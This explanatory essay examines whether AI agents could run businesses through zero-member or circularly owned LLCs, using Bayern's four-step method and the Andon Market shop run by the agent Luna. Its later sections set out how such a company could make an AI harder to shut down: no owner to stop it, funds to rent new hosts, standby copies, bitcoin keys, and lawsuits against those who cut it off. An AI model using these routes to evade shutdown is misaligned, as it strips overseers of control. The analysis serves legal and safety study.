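# AI-run companies without human members and the problem of shutting them down

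## Companies, their owners and what it means to shut down an AI

In an AI-run company, an AI system makes the business decisions, whoever owns the company. If people own it, they can ordinarily overrule the software or switch it off. Some legal scholars think the law of many US states would also let the owners leave and the company continue, with software in charge of its money and contracts. The law professor Shawn Bayern, in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, argues that software can already get legal personhood in this way, or "a very close surrogate of it". Simon Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, thinks this requires a "somewhat tortured" reading of the statutes. The dispute matters for AI safety because a company can rent computers, pay bills and hire lawyers, which might make an AI that controls one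 harder to shut down. But a company also has an entry in a public register and an address for lawsuits, which might make the AI easier to shut down.

### Legal persons that are not people

A legal entity is an organisation that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Lawyers also call it a juridical or juristic person, in contrast to a natural person, which is a human being. Companies are the most common kind, but Chesterman's examples include temples in India and a river in New Zealand. He writes that a corporation can typically also take on debt and be convicted of crimes.

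A company owns property and owes debts separately from its owner. When a company buys a van, the van belongs to the company, and if it fails to pay, the seller sues the company and can generally collect only from what the company has.

These powers are much narrower than the rights of a human being, and they have a different basis. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) write in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that the law creates corporate persons, whereas it recognises human ones. A legislature can create a company and abolish it. A human being exists whether or not any registry has recorded the birth, and recognition as a human person brings rights to life, to due process and to freedom from slavery. Companies have some constitutional protections, and the United States has arguably gone furthest in granting them, but Chesterman notes that even there a company has no right against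 self-incrimination.

"Personhood for AI" can mean that an AI might deserve the standing of a human being, or that an AI might operate a company and so use the company's powers without anyone deciding what the AI itself deserves. The debate over AI-run companies is about the second meaning. Alexander and colleagues find that wherever the law has ruled on the matter, it treats AI systems as objects rather than persons. If an AI ran a company, the company rather than the AI would therefore own property and sign contracts, but the AI would choose what the company bought and agreed to.

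### A shop with one owner

The debate centres on the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible US company form governed mainly by a private agreement, whose owners are not personally liable for its debts. Each state has its own LLC statute, and Delaware's is a convenient example.

Suppose Ruth wants to open a stationery shop in Wilmington. She files a short certificate with the Delaware Secretary of State, giving the company's name, registered office and registered agent. Four terms in the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* describe who does what.

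- **Member.** A member is an owner. Ruth is the only one. She puts in the money and takes the profits.
- **Manager.** The manager runs the business and need not own any of it. Ruth could do the job herself or appoint her nephew. The statutory definition requires a "person", a term that covers human beings and a long list of organisations, from partnerships to foreign governments. The list ends with a catch-all for "any other individual or entity", but software does not appear in it.
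- **Operating agreement.** This is the private contract that sets how the company makes decisions and who gets what. It can be written, oral or merely implied, it is valid with only one party to it, and it binds the manager and the company even if neither has signed it. Ruth does not have to file it anywhere.
- **Registered agent.** The agent has an address in Delaware and accepts legal papers there on the company's behalf. It makes no business decisions. If a court officer cannot find anyone to hand the papers to, delivery to the Secretary of State has the same legal effect, so the company cannot escape a lawsuit by being hard to find.

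The company must also give its registered agent the name, business address and telephone number of a human being who can receive messages. This is one of the few places where the statute requires a human. The contact can be an employee or an outsider whom the company has designated, and needs no say over the business.

Most of the flexibility comes from the operating agreement. Many of the statute's rules apply "unless otherwise provided" in that agreement, and Bayern points out that the agreement can give legal effect to the output of a computer program. Some businesses already pay their owners by formulas that software calculates and no human follows in detail. Ruth could likewise write into the agreement that the company will order whatever stock a program selects. As long as she remains a member, though, she can override the program by changing the agreement. Bayern accepts this limit,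 and his argument depends on a company that has lost its last member.

In April 2026 the startup Andon Labs opened a real shop roughly of this kind, a San Francisco boutique called Andon Market that is managed by an AI agent named Luna (an agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text). The television station KTVU reported in *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, and that its early mistakes included large unnecessary orders. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), the agent handles hiring, stock, pricing and suppliers while human attendants serve customers.

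Andon Labs, a conventional company, signed the lease for Andon Market, the trade site blooloop reported. It also formally employs the shop's two full-time staff, according to Fortune (2026). The shop's website describes it as "AI-owned" and gives Luna the title of "Owner". Luna does much of a manager's work, but Andon Labs can end the experiment when it likes.

### What counts as a shutdown

Shutdown here means halting every running copy of an AI system and preventing anyone from restarting it. Both conditions matter because software is easy to copy and a halted system is easy to restart.

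At the core of an AI agent is a model, a very large set of numbers called weights. A separate program sends requests to the model, reads its answers and carries them out, for example by sending an email or placing an order. The model and the program often run on computers belonging to different firms. Luna, for example, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to AI Directory, so Anthropic made the model but a different firm opened the shop.

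In *The Law of Stop*, Oren Perez (2026) lists six places at which someone could interrupt such a system: the model, the program's connections to outside tools, the server running the program, the servers running the model, the underlying processors and the power supply. None is enough alone. If the model stops producing output, instructions it has already issued may still take effect. If the program's server goes down, the program can start again on another one. Even cutting the power does not undo messages already sent or payments already completed.

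On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. After it trained a new safeguard, access returned in stages, and by 1 July one of the two models, Fable 5, was available worldwide again. Users lost access completely, but for less than three weeks, so the withdrawal did not meet the second half of the definition of a shutdown used here.

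Lawmakers have defined shutdown differently. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed, defined a "full shutdown" as ending the training of a model and the operation of the model and its derivatives, including unmodified copies. The definition covered only models and copies "controlled by a developer", so a copy that someone else had downloaded could have gone on running. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, treats stopping a model's output, ending users' access, suspending particular accounts and shutting the technology down as separate actions. A firm under a stop order would have to preserve the model's weights. The order would therefore halt the model without deleting it, and whoever holds the weights could run it again.

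Getting an AI to cooperate with shutdown is also an engineering problem. For the most dangerous cases, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the task as designing agents that shut down on request and do not try to prevent the request, yet otherwise pursue their goals competently. Company law cannot solve that problem, but it is more relevant to a point Perez makes about the agent's program. A model that resists shutdown only produces output, which the program has to carry out. People can therefore stop the program by ordinary means, such as revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. In a business, however, those accounts and passwords usually belong to a company.

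### Who can bring a shutdown about

Four parties can normally halt an AI that works for a business, each for a different reason.

| Who | What gives them the power | What may carry on regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the business | Controls the accounts and passwords the agent uses, and can cancel the contracts with developer and host | Copies that other people run; orders already sent |
| Developer of the model | Holds the weights and, for most commercial models, runs the servers that answer requests | The agent's program, which could call a different model; any copy of the weights that others have downloaded |
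| Host (the firm or person whose computers run the AI) | Has physical control of the machines | The same software on another host's machines |
| Court or state | Can order the other three to act and penalise them if they refuse | Whatever lies outside the control of those who receive the order |

The owner is in the easiest position, because Ruth needs no evidence of danger and no one's permission to stop using a program in her own shop. Developers and hosts have to consider their contracts with her, and they may not know what the program is doing. Courts and agencies have the widest authority but can seldom shut a system down themselves, so they have to work through the people who can. Perez concludes that the developer, the deployer (the business using the AI) and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of an agentic system, but none can stop all of it. He also finds that no US law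 written specifically for AI empowers anyone to halt a running system. This is consistent with the June 2026 order, which was an export-control measure.

### How a company ends

Closing the company is missing from the table because it does not, by itself, halt anything.

A company usually ends in stages. It first dissolves, after which it still exists but may continue only to close its affairs. Under the Delaware Code, an LLC dissolves at a time or event named in its operating agreement, when members with more than two-thirds of the interest in profits vote to dissolve it, or when a court decrees it. With some exceptions, it also dissolves when it has no members left. If Ruth died, her personal representative would ordinarily have 90 days to agree to continue the company and to either become a member or name someone who would.

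After dissolution, the manager normally winds up the company, or the members do if there is no manager, though a court can appoint a trustee instead. The work is to finish the lawsuits, sell the property and "gradually settle and close" the business. Creditors are paid before members. The company must also provide for claims that nobody has made yet if known facts make them likely to surface within ten years. The winding-up provision contains no deadline, and most kinds of dissolution can be revoked until the last filing.

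That last filing is a certificate of cancellation. Under the Delaware Code, an LLC remains a "separate legal entity" until its original certificate is cancelled. The provisions on dissolution and winding up do not mention the company's software. If an AI kept the accounts and handled the orders, the person winding up the company might well want to keep the AI running until the final week.

### Three things that can end separately

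Suppose now that Ruth has an AI agent run her shop. The agent is a software process running on a host's computers, the company is a legal entity, and the business activity is the buying and selling of stationery. Any one of these can end while the other two continue.

**The software ends.** The host closes the account and the agent stops. Ruth and her assistant go back to setting prices by hand. The company still exists and the shop still sells notebooks.

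**The company ends.** Ruth merges her LLC into a larger one, which survives. Under Delaware law, the merger filing cancels her company's certificate, and the company ceases to exist without any winding up. The larger company takes over the lease, the stock and the account with the host. The agent keeps running during the merger, and customers notice nothing.

Ruth closes the shop, sells the stock and gives up the premises, but never dissolves the LLC. By default, a Delaware LLC exists indefinitely, and it may pursue any lawful purpose except banking, for profit or not. The company keeps its bank account and continues paying the host, so the agent keeps running, with money available but no shop to manage.

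The last case is harmless as long as Ruth is the company's member, since she can rewrite the operating agreement, cancel the hosting account or vote to dissolve the company. She can do any of these simply because she no longer sees the point of the expense. Without her, the first row of the table is empty. The developer, the host and the courts keep whatever powers they had, but the host's paying customer is now a company whose decisions come from the software that somebody may want to stop. The question is what changes when the company that owns or pays for an AI answers only to that AI.

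## How a company could be left with no members and an AI in charge

Bayern claims that Ruth could bring this about on purpose, with a suitable contract and a resignation. His idea started from Bitcoin, a digital currency that works without banks. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, observed that Bitcoin lets a program take payment from customers and pay its own bills. A program that sells data storage could rent the computers it needs and go on trading on nobody's behalf. So could the software behind a network of vending machines, which would pay people in bitcoin to install and refill them. But if a supplier took the program's money and delivered nothing, it would be unclear who could sue. Bayern proposed that the program operate through a zero-member LLC, an LLC that continues to exist after its last owner has left.

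Meir Dan-Cohen had already imagined an ownerless company in 1986, a corporation that buys back all its own shares. Bayern contributed a method that uses an ordinary type of company and, he argues, statutes already in force. He has since defended it in several articles and a book, *Autonomous Organizations* (2021).

The motive for giving a working business away to its own software is less obvious. Bayern suggested that some developers would do it for the technical challenge, and that customers might help to fund a service with no owner taking a profit. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), Bayern, Burri and colleagues added the example of a wealthy founder who wants an online archive to last for ever and trusts software more than human successors to look after it.

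### From one owner to none in four steps

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method as follows:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company takes whatever actions an autonomous system determines.
3. The founder transfers to the company the machines the system runs on and any intellectual property in it.
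4. The founder withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

Nobody inside the company can then overrule the software. Such a company is one kind of "algorithmic entity", LoPucki's term in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) for a legal entity controlled by an algorithm with no human controller. The state can still regulate the company or move to dissolve it, and anyone with a claim can sue. A company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default, so the software would need a way to hire a lawyer. Bayern thinks the founder could arrange this in advance by putting a lawyer on retainer with power only to defend the company.

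The method works only if an operating agreement can give legal effect to a program's output, the founder can hand over the necessary assets and leave, and the company can then continue without members.

*The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2015) argues that algorithms can have legal effect in the same way agreements do, so a company can bind itself to a program's decisions just as it can to a profit-sharing formula. The program doesn't have to be intelligent. The only condition is that its output be verifiable, which means roughly that someone could prove it to a court.

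Delaware's statute requires a manager to be a "person", but this doesn't affect Bayern's design because the AI holds no office. The agreement determines what the company does by referring to a program. Bayern's colleague Lauren Scholz has argued that contracts that defer to algorithms may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce far vaguer agreements, and that a founder can add detail.

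Transferring the assets raises no legal problem, but it may raise a practical one. Bayern wrote as if the founder owned the whole system, whereas Luna, the agent that manages Andon Market, runs on a model that belongs to Anthropic. A founder whose agent ran on a rented model could transfer the agent's program, accounts and budget, but the company would have to keep renting the model.

Nearly all the dispute has been about whether the company can continue without members.

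### Two companies that own each other

Bayern describes a variant that uses two companies so that neither is left without a member. The founder creates two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that defers to an algorithm. A then admits B as a member, B admits A, and the founder withdraws from both. Each company now has exactly one member, the other company. Since one LLC may be a member of another, this would satisfy a court that required each company to have a member.

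Tracing control of A does not lead to a human being, because A's only member is B, B can act only as its own agreement directs, and that agreement requires it to follow the algorithm. Corporation law has long restricted circular control. Under Delaware's corporation statute, a corporation may not vote its own shares, or have another company that it controls vote them, because directors could otherwise use those votes to keep themselves in office. Bayern finds no equivalent rule in the typical LLC statute, and adds that such a rule would make no difference because neither company ever needs to vote. The founder could also form the two companies in different states, which would make it harder for an opponent to gather evidence and find a court with jurisdiction over both.

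If a court or a state authority shut B down, A would lose its only member, and the question the variant was meant to avoid would come back.

### What the statutes provide when the last member goes

More than twenty states base their LLC laws on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute written by the Uniform Law Commission. Under the act, an LLC dissolves after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". It matters for Bayern's argument whether this rule is mandatory or a default that the operating agreement can replace.

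The best support for Bayern's argument is the text of the uniform act, which lists the rules that an agreement may not change. Bayern noticed in 2014 that the list includes court-ordered dissolution for fraud, oppression or illegality but omits the 90-day rule. He acknowledged that this might be an oversight, but a later comment by the drafters makes that less likely. Bayern reports that the comment describes the events that dissolve an LLC as default rules, except for dissolution by a court or by the state's administrative action. Going by the text, a founder in a state that has adopted these provisions unchanged can therefore write an agreement that extends or abolishes the 90-day limit.

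New York's statute is more ambiguous. An LLC there dissolves "at any time there are no members", except that the statute allows "one hundred eighty days or such other period" as the operating agreement provides, counted from the event that ended the last membership. Bayern reads this as express permission for an LLC to exist without members for as long as its agreement specifies. The agreement can change the number of days, but a period of this kind is normally a deadline for doing something, such as finding a successor, and a court might not accept a "period" of a thousand years. Bayern's own 2019 essay describes the New York provision as letting an LLC "exist temporarily without members".

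Delaware, where Ruth has her shop, offers him less. An operating agreement can change the 90 days that a dead owner's personal representative has to continue the company, but the company survives only if the representative fills the vacant membership. On a plain reading, the agreement can therefore extend the time for finding a new member but cannot remove the need for one.

However, one permissive state might be enough. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal governance, so a founder in Delaware could form the LLC elsewhere. Bayern points to Virginia, whose statute allowed people to create an LLC without members and set no default time limit for replacing the last member. His quotations from the uniform act and the New York and Virginia statutes date from 2019 or earlier, and states may have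 amended their laws since.

### Scherer's objections

Bayern's main critic on these points is Matthew Scherer, first in a series of blog posts and then in an article, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). Scherer's argument rests partly on definitions. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so in his view "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". He also argues that the uniform act recognises only companies run by members or managers, and that New York's use of "him or her" for a manager shows that the legislature expected humans to be in control.

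Bayern answers each of these objections from the text. New York's definitions apply "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the statute deals with LLCs that have no members. The uniform act defines a member-managed company as one that is not manager-managed, so every LLC is one or the other, even if nobody is managing it. Companies have managed other companies for decades under statutes that use the pronouns "his or her". Since 1953, the Uniform Law Commission has also told its drafters, "Do not include substantive provisions in a definition."

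Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions, but his evidence that the law already tolerates memberless companies is more limited than it first looks. Several statutes let people register a "shelf" LLC, which sits unused until a buyer joins it as a member. This shows that a company can legally exist without members. But a shelf company is waiting for its first member, and Bayern concedes that it differs from a company that trades on its own. He and his co-authors also wrote in 2017 that state LLC statutes "often do not permit or envision" an independent entity of this type, before describing his method for creating one.

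Scherer also argued that dissolution destroys a company, citing a 1934 New York decision that described a dissolved corporation as extinct and unable to sue. Bayern replied that New York's highest court reversed that decision the following year. Under modern statutes a dissolved company can still own property and bring lawsuits while it winds up, so the company would still exist even if a court held that the founder's withdrawal had dissolved it.

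Bayern also considers a broader objection, that courts would find the whole scheme absurd and refuse to apply the statutes literally. In response, he questions how the issue would reach a court. Suppose software uses an LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that software controls the LLC. They have suffered no legal wrong, so it is hard to see what they could sue for. If the seller sued, a court that unwound the sale would have to decide who gets the house and the money. An online business run the same way might have completed millions of transactions by then. Bayern also thinks legislatures favour such experiments, and cites a Vermont statute that lets an LLC use blockchain technology, a kind of shared digital record, for all or part of its governance.

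This answer works well against a neighbour who merely dislikes the arrangement, but less well against a creditor, an heir or a state attorney, who would have a concrete interest in the company's assets or conduct. Bayern accepts that the state and other eligible parties could seek to dissolve the company. The Vermont law, as he quotes it, concerns how a company makes decisions and does not show that a company can do without members. His reading of the uniform act remains plausible, but it is a prediction of how judges would rule on a question they have not yet had to decide.

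### Häusermann's objections and the law outside the United States

In *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems* (2016), the Swiss lawyer Daniel Häusermann found that Swiss law allows software to manage a company's activities but requires a governing body with at least one human on it. Switzerland does not permit corporations or LLCs without members, but he thought a not-for-profit foundation could own an autonomous system. He also doubted that many people would want an ownerless company. Once AI could run a business, he expected more demand for businesses with human beneficiaries, who would want a say.

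In the 2019 essay, Bayern does not reply directly to Häusermann. The essay's argument concerns American statutes, so the Swiss rules do not contradict it. Bayern comes closest to the point about demand when discussing organisations that serve non-members. Bayern imagines one whose software awards grants to anyone who produces a mathematical proof that a computer can check, and another that benefits whoever is using a particular computer network at the time. The founders of such an organisation might not want to give anyone a member's rights. These examples show that an ownerless company could serve human purposes, but they don't show how many people would want one.

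In 2017, Bayern and five co-authors, including Häusermann, compared the law of Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom and found nothing as flexible as the American LLC.

German lawyers have argued about memberless companies since 1915. The German limited company, the GmbH, needs at least one member when it is formed, but it can lose its only member later, for example by acquiring all its own shares or inheriting them from its owner. A few scholars think that such a company could last indefinitely, while others think that any act that would leave a company without members is void. The prevailing view is that it can exist for a transitional period before dissolution. One of the main arguments against letting it continue is that it has nobody to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues point out that this argument is much weaker if software can make them. However, only a human being may be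 a director of a GmbH, so the software could not formally take charge.

Swiss law makes it hard for a corporation to have no members, partly because a corporation may not vote its own shares. If it owned all of them, nobody could vote at the annual meeting. The same reasoning rules out a subsidiary owning all of its parent, so Bayern's two-company variant would not work either. A foundation avoids this problem because it never has members, but the Swiss government requires it to have at least three trustees, all of them human, and a public authority supervises it permanently. Its purpose must also benefit someone, so a foundation that existed only to keep an AI running might not qualify.

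A human director does not guarantee human control. Bayern and colleagues note that the director of a Swiss company could leave every decision to software. Courts might then hold the director liable as if the decisions were the director's own, but the shareholders could promise to cover the cost.

A British company also needs at least one human director. British law doesn't require one for a limited liability partnership (LLP), which combines features of a company and a partnership. An LLP needs two members, and both may be companies. The members could agree that the LLP will act on a program's output, although any British company among them would have a human director.

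Bayern and colleagues also describe a more speculative version in which both members leave at the same moment. A member who knowingly carries on an LLP's business alone for more than six months becomes personally liable, but here no member would remain. The statute does not end the LLP automatically. Bayern and colleagues doubt that the arrangement would be stable. A creditor could ask a court to wind the LLP up. The LLP also could not file valid accounts, because a member has to authenticate them, and the registrar could eventually strike it off.

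They leave open how far Germany or any other country would tolerate an American zero-member LLC that came to do business there.

### When a sole owner dies

A founder who withdraws on purpose has prepared the paperwork, but a company can also lose its last member by accident. Bayern's example in 2014 was an LLC that manages a family's assets. When one parent dies, the other becomes the only member. When that parent dies too, the children who meet a certain condition have thirty days to elect to take over. Under this ordinary arrangement, the company may have no members for up to thirty days.

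Suppose Ruth dies suddenly. Her operating agreement commits the company to buying whatever stock the AI agent selects and contains no instructions about her death. The next morning the agent places its usual order with a paper supplier. The company still exists, it has money in the bank, and its agreement is still in force. If Bayern is right about agreements and algorithms, the order binds the company just as it would have the day before.

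Ruth's personal representative now has 90 days to act. If Ruth's daughter becomes the new member, she can rewrite the agreement, close the agent's accounts or change nothing. The company has had no owner for some weeks, and its suppliers may never find out about the gap.

If nobody comes forward, the company dissolves, but dissolution doesn't stop the software. Bayern argues that an algorithm could control even a dissolved company, at least for the purposes of winding up. The agent could properly sell the remaining notebooks and use the money to pay the landlord. Ordering stock for next Christmas would be much harder to justify, because a dissolved company may continue only to close its affairs. But New York's highest court wrote in the 1935 case that "change of status is invisible to the world," and the paper supplier has no way of telling that the company has dissolved.

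An accident of this kind is unlikely to last, because Ruth's heirs will look for the value of the business and the landlord will notice if the rent stops. The company could continue indefinitely only if Ruth had planned for it. She would have had to form it in a state where the agreement can remove the time limit, remove that limit, and take away the right to step in that her heirs have under ordinary succession law. Bayern's method works only if the founder removes that right.

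### Four arrangements that look alike from outside

A customer of an AI-run company usually cannot tell who owns it. At least four ownership arrangements are possible, and they differ in who inside the company could overrule the AI.

| Arrangement | Who inside the company can overrule the AI | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No members | Nobody | A state law that lets the company survive its last member's departure |
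| Two companies that own each other | Nobody, since each company's only member is the other | LLC statutes that allow the circle, and the survival of both companies |
| A human owner in name only | The owner in theory, but hardly ever in practice | An agreement that makes intervention nearly impossible, or an owner who will not intervene |
| A real human owner with an AI manager | The owner, at any time | Ordinary company law |

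No court appears to have ruled on either of the arrangements without a human owner. Bayern's 2014 and 2019 essays cite no such case, and in 2017 Bayern and colleagues knew of no litigation over the British versions. None of these works names an existing company of either kind, and in 2019 Bayern still wrote of the answers that would come when "we see the structures in practice". This is only weak evidence that no such company exists, because operating agreements are private and, as Bayern notes, a founder could name a member who does not exist.

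A company without members might still depend on a human. Bayern and colleagues point out that once the founder has gone, nobody has the power to amend the agreement when circumstances change. The AI might then hire a programmer to adapt its software. That programmer could become the only person with real influence over the company, despite having no formal role in it.

Ownership in name only is the easiest of the unusual arrangements to set up, because it doesn't depend on a disputed reading of any statute. Bayern describes an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and paid a small sum to join. The operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new business decision or any change to the agreement. Twenty members have promised in advance to vote no, so at most 980 can vote yes and no proposal can pass.

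A less extravagant version needs four people who like the project. They agree that no one may interfere with the algorithm without unanimous consent, and they sign contracts promising not to interfere. Even a single owner can give up control, because the uniform act allows the company's agreement to require an outsider's approval for amendments. Courts can dissolve an unworkable company, but they rarely do, and they judge workability by the agreement's terms. Having human members is therefore poor evidence that a human could stop the AI.

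Bayern considers a company too fragile for his purposes if its founder stays on as the only member under an ordinary agreement, because the software's freedom would then depend on the founder's continued cooperation. A draft bill in Delaware would create a separate legal form, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), for companies with one member and an AI manager.

Andon Market, the best-known real case, appears to have an owner, Andon Labs, which is itself a company. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market* (2026), Luna, the AI running the shop, called itself the "owner and operator" but also described the shop as "fully owned by Andon Labs Inc." An AI's account of its own legal position proves little either way, but the transactions suggest that Andon Labs is the owner, since it signed the lease and employs the staff. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store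 and orders too many candles* reports that Andon Labs also committed to $7,500 a month in rent and obtained the permits. Axios calls Andon Labs an "arm" of Anthropic, while Accounting Today describes it as a separate company that has worked with Anthropic, but on both accounts a conventional business backs the shop.

Luna does seem to act independently in daily business. In Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business*, which Luna wrote, the agent reported that it had access to the bank account and ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards without prior human approval. According to Fortune, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs describes the company's shops and cafés as having no human "decision-makers".

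That description is too strong for the larger decisions. Luna told Sherwood News that changes to opening hours, large purchases and shifts in policy need approval from a board at Andon Labs. When one board member questioned Luna's habit of reordering bottled water, Luna cancelled the order. Luna had also been criticized for deferring to the board too often. Luna said its program runs on Andon Labs' own infrastructure. Andon Labs could end the experiment by switching the program off, without dissolving a company or going to court, and reopen the shop the next day under a human manager.

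## Why a company could make its AI harder to stop

Andon Labs can switch Luna off because it owns the business and runs the program. Suppose instead that Ruth has followed Bayern's four steps, in a state whose law lets an LLC survive without members. She has put the shop's AI agent in charge, handed everything over to the company and left. Anyone who now wants to stop the agent is an outsider. The argument that this makes the agent harder to stop has five premises:

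1. The company has no owner who could order the agent to stop.
2. The company owns the agent's equipment or holds the contract with its host, so an outsider who cuts the agent off needs a legal ground.
3. The company has money to pay for computing and to start the agent again elsewhere.
4. The company does not end when its founders die or leave.
5. The company can contest a shutdown in its own name.

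Neither Bayern nor LoPucki makes the argument in this form. Bayern describes most of these features as possibilities his design allows, and LoPucki treats several of them as dangers. The claim that an outsider needs a legal ground, like most of what follows about shutdown, is an inference from ordinary property and contract law.

A program that pays the hosting bill every month and forwards any lawsuit to a lawyer would be hard to shut down even if it didn't want to survive. LoPucki thinks such systems would care about self-preservation only as a means to some other goal, if at all.

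### No owner to give the order

Bayern's premise is that once the founder has left, nobody inside the company can overrule the software. Under LoPucki's definition of algorithmic control, even the human who created the algorithm can no longer modify it.

Once Ruth leaves, therefore, nobody can stop the agent on a whim, for instance because they find it unsettling. A host, a developer or a court could still stop it, but would want a better reason.

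An owner may rarely use this power, though, because someone who is making money from an AI has a motive to leave it running and may be slower than others to believe that it is dangerous. If Ruth would never have intervened, her departure does little to make the AI harder to stop.

But other people can put pressure on an owner. LoPucki points out that a government can threaten to imprison the human who controls a company, and that friends, relatives and colleagues can apply social pressure when the company does something abhorrent but legal. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes a related argument by Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre about what they call M-corps, companies run by machines with no accountable person behind them. An M-corp, they argue, faces a fine or dissolution at worst, so it can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds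 the expected fine, whereas a human-run competitor must also consider the chance that someone goes to prison.

Most AI-run companies will probably have an owner, as Andon Market does, and the argument fails for them. The A-corp, a company form that Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed for AI-run businesses, would also have human owners, according to *How to Count AIs* (2026). The argument still applies to companies without members, pairs of companies that own each other, and companies whose human owner cannot or will not intervene.

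### Outsiders need a legal ground

Suppose that a month after handing everything over, Ruth regrets it. She still remembers the hosting account password, so she logs in and closes the account. This would have been an ordinary business decision before she withdrew, but now she is interfering with someone else's property and contract, and the company could sue her for the lost sales. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also makes it a crime to damage a computer system intentionally and without authorisation, and making a system unavailable can count as damage.

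American courts have long excused people who destroy property to avert a public disaster, so Ruth might have a defence if the agent were about to cause one, but not if she had merely changed her mind.

An AI with no known owner would be in a weaker position than one owned by a company. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes a hypothetical automated newsletter that collects articles, emails them to subscribers and takes payments, and that would keep running if the record of its owners were lost. Fagan proposes that when software like this runs on a cloud provider's servers, it should belong to the first party who gains decrypted access and takes custody of it, and that governments or charities could offer bounties to encourage people to try. The new owner could presumably then switch it off. If adopted, the rule would give outsiders a lawful way to take control of an ownerless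 AI. It would not apply to Ruth's agent, because her company owns the agent, even though the company itself may have no owner.

Although a host needs a legal ground to cut off a customer's machine, it is technically able to do so without one, and without the customer's consent. Hosts also write their own contracts, which commonly let them suspend a customer who fails to pay, breaks the law or threatens the security of others, and often limit what they owe if they make a mistake. A host that acts under a suspension term already has its legal ground and doesn't need to ask a court first.

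If the agent runs on a computer in the back room of the shop, there is no hosting provider, but the shop assistant or the landlord can unplug it, and the electricity company can cut the supply. The shop assistant might lose the job, and the AI-run company might claim compensation, but the agent would be off in the meantime.

The need for a legal ground therefore delays people more than it stops them. How long they hesitate probably depends on what they can see. A host has an obvious reason to suspend the company's account if it detects an attack coming from that account, but it may have no reason under its contract if it learns only that the company has no human owner, especially if the company pays on time.

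### Money for computing and for a fresh start

According to LoPucki, running a business by algorithm through a legal entity requires the entity, the algorithm, a computer, internet access and the ability to pay for them. Profits could cover the running costs, making the company self-sufficient as well as autonomous. In 2018 he thought that a simple business, such as a network of vending machines, might need a computer costing only a few hundred dollars. He estimated that a machine able to run a modified copy of Watson, IBM's question-answering system, would cost between $500,000 and $1 million, and he expected such costs to fall.

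The claim that a company able to pay its agent's bills could also keep the agent running after a shutdown attempt is again partly an inference. If Ruth's host closed the account, the company could use its savings to rent computers from another firm and restart the agent, so the host would have stopped it only temporarily.

This would take more than money. Somebody or something must have kept a copy of the agent's program and records outside the closed account. A process that has stopped cannot hire a new host, so a second copy would have to be running already, or a human contractor would need standing instructions to restart it. The agent also needs a model. If Ruth's agent runs on a rented one and the developer refuses further service, the company would have to switch to another, and the agent might then behave differently or do the job badly. A company that owned its machines and held a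 copy of the weights would have fewer suppliers who could refuse it.

The savings are also vulnerable because most businesses keep their money in a bank, which can freeze the account. Bitcoin is harder to freeze because no bank holds it, and Bayern notes that for many practical purposes a sender needs no permission from local regulators. Whoever has the private keys can spend the money, and the agent can hold those keys. The company would still have to find a host, a lawyer and suppliers who accept bitcoin.

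### Outlasting the founders

Bayern and colleagues say the four steps could produce "a perpetual LLC" that keeps its status without further intervention from any existing legal person. They do not connect this with shutdown, but comparing such an LLC with a business that has no company shows why it matters.

Suppose Ruth had run the shop in her own name and paid for hosting with her personal bank card. Once her bank learned that she had died, it would freeze her account. The next hosting bill would go unpaid, and after a few reminders the host would delete the agent without anyone having considered whether it was dangerous. But a company's bank account doesn't close because a former owner has died, so the payments would continue.

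An ordinary company also survives its founder, but someone inherits the founder's power over it. Ruth's daughter would normally inherit her mother's membership and, with it, the right to switch off the agent. A zero-member LLC has no membership to inherit, so nobody receives that right.

The law may not allow this, since the company survives only on Bayern's contested reading of some state statutes. Even if he is right, the company would have to keep a registered agent, pay its state fees, and adapt when leases expire and developers withdraw old models. In 2017, Bayern and colleagues expected AI systems and humans to depend on each other for the foreseeable future. Luna's work at Andon Market suggests that software can now do more of the adapting itself, but that shop can rely on Andon Labs when something goes wrong.

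Bayern and colleagues also ask how long a company in its final phase could continue, and whether the law should set a time limit. They note that rules meant for a transition have more than once become permanent. They mention *Jarndyce v. Jarndyce*, the seemingly endless inheritance case in Dickens's *Bleak House*, which ended when the estate had no money left to pay the lawyers.

### A party that can object

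If an AI had no company and no owner, nobody could sue a host for deleting it, because the law treats the AI as an object and objects cannot sue. Ruth's company could sue, and LoPucki thinks it would also have rights to a lawyer and to freedom from unreasonable search and seizure. The company could argue that a host that suspended its account had broken their contract, or that an official who seized its server had no authority to take its property.

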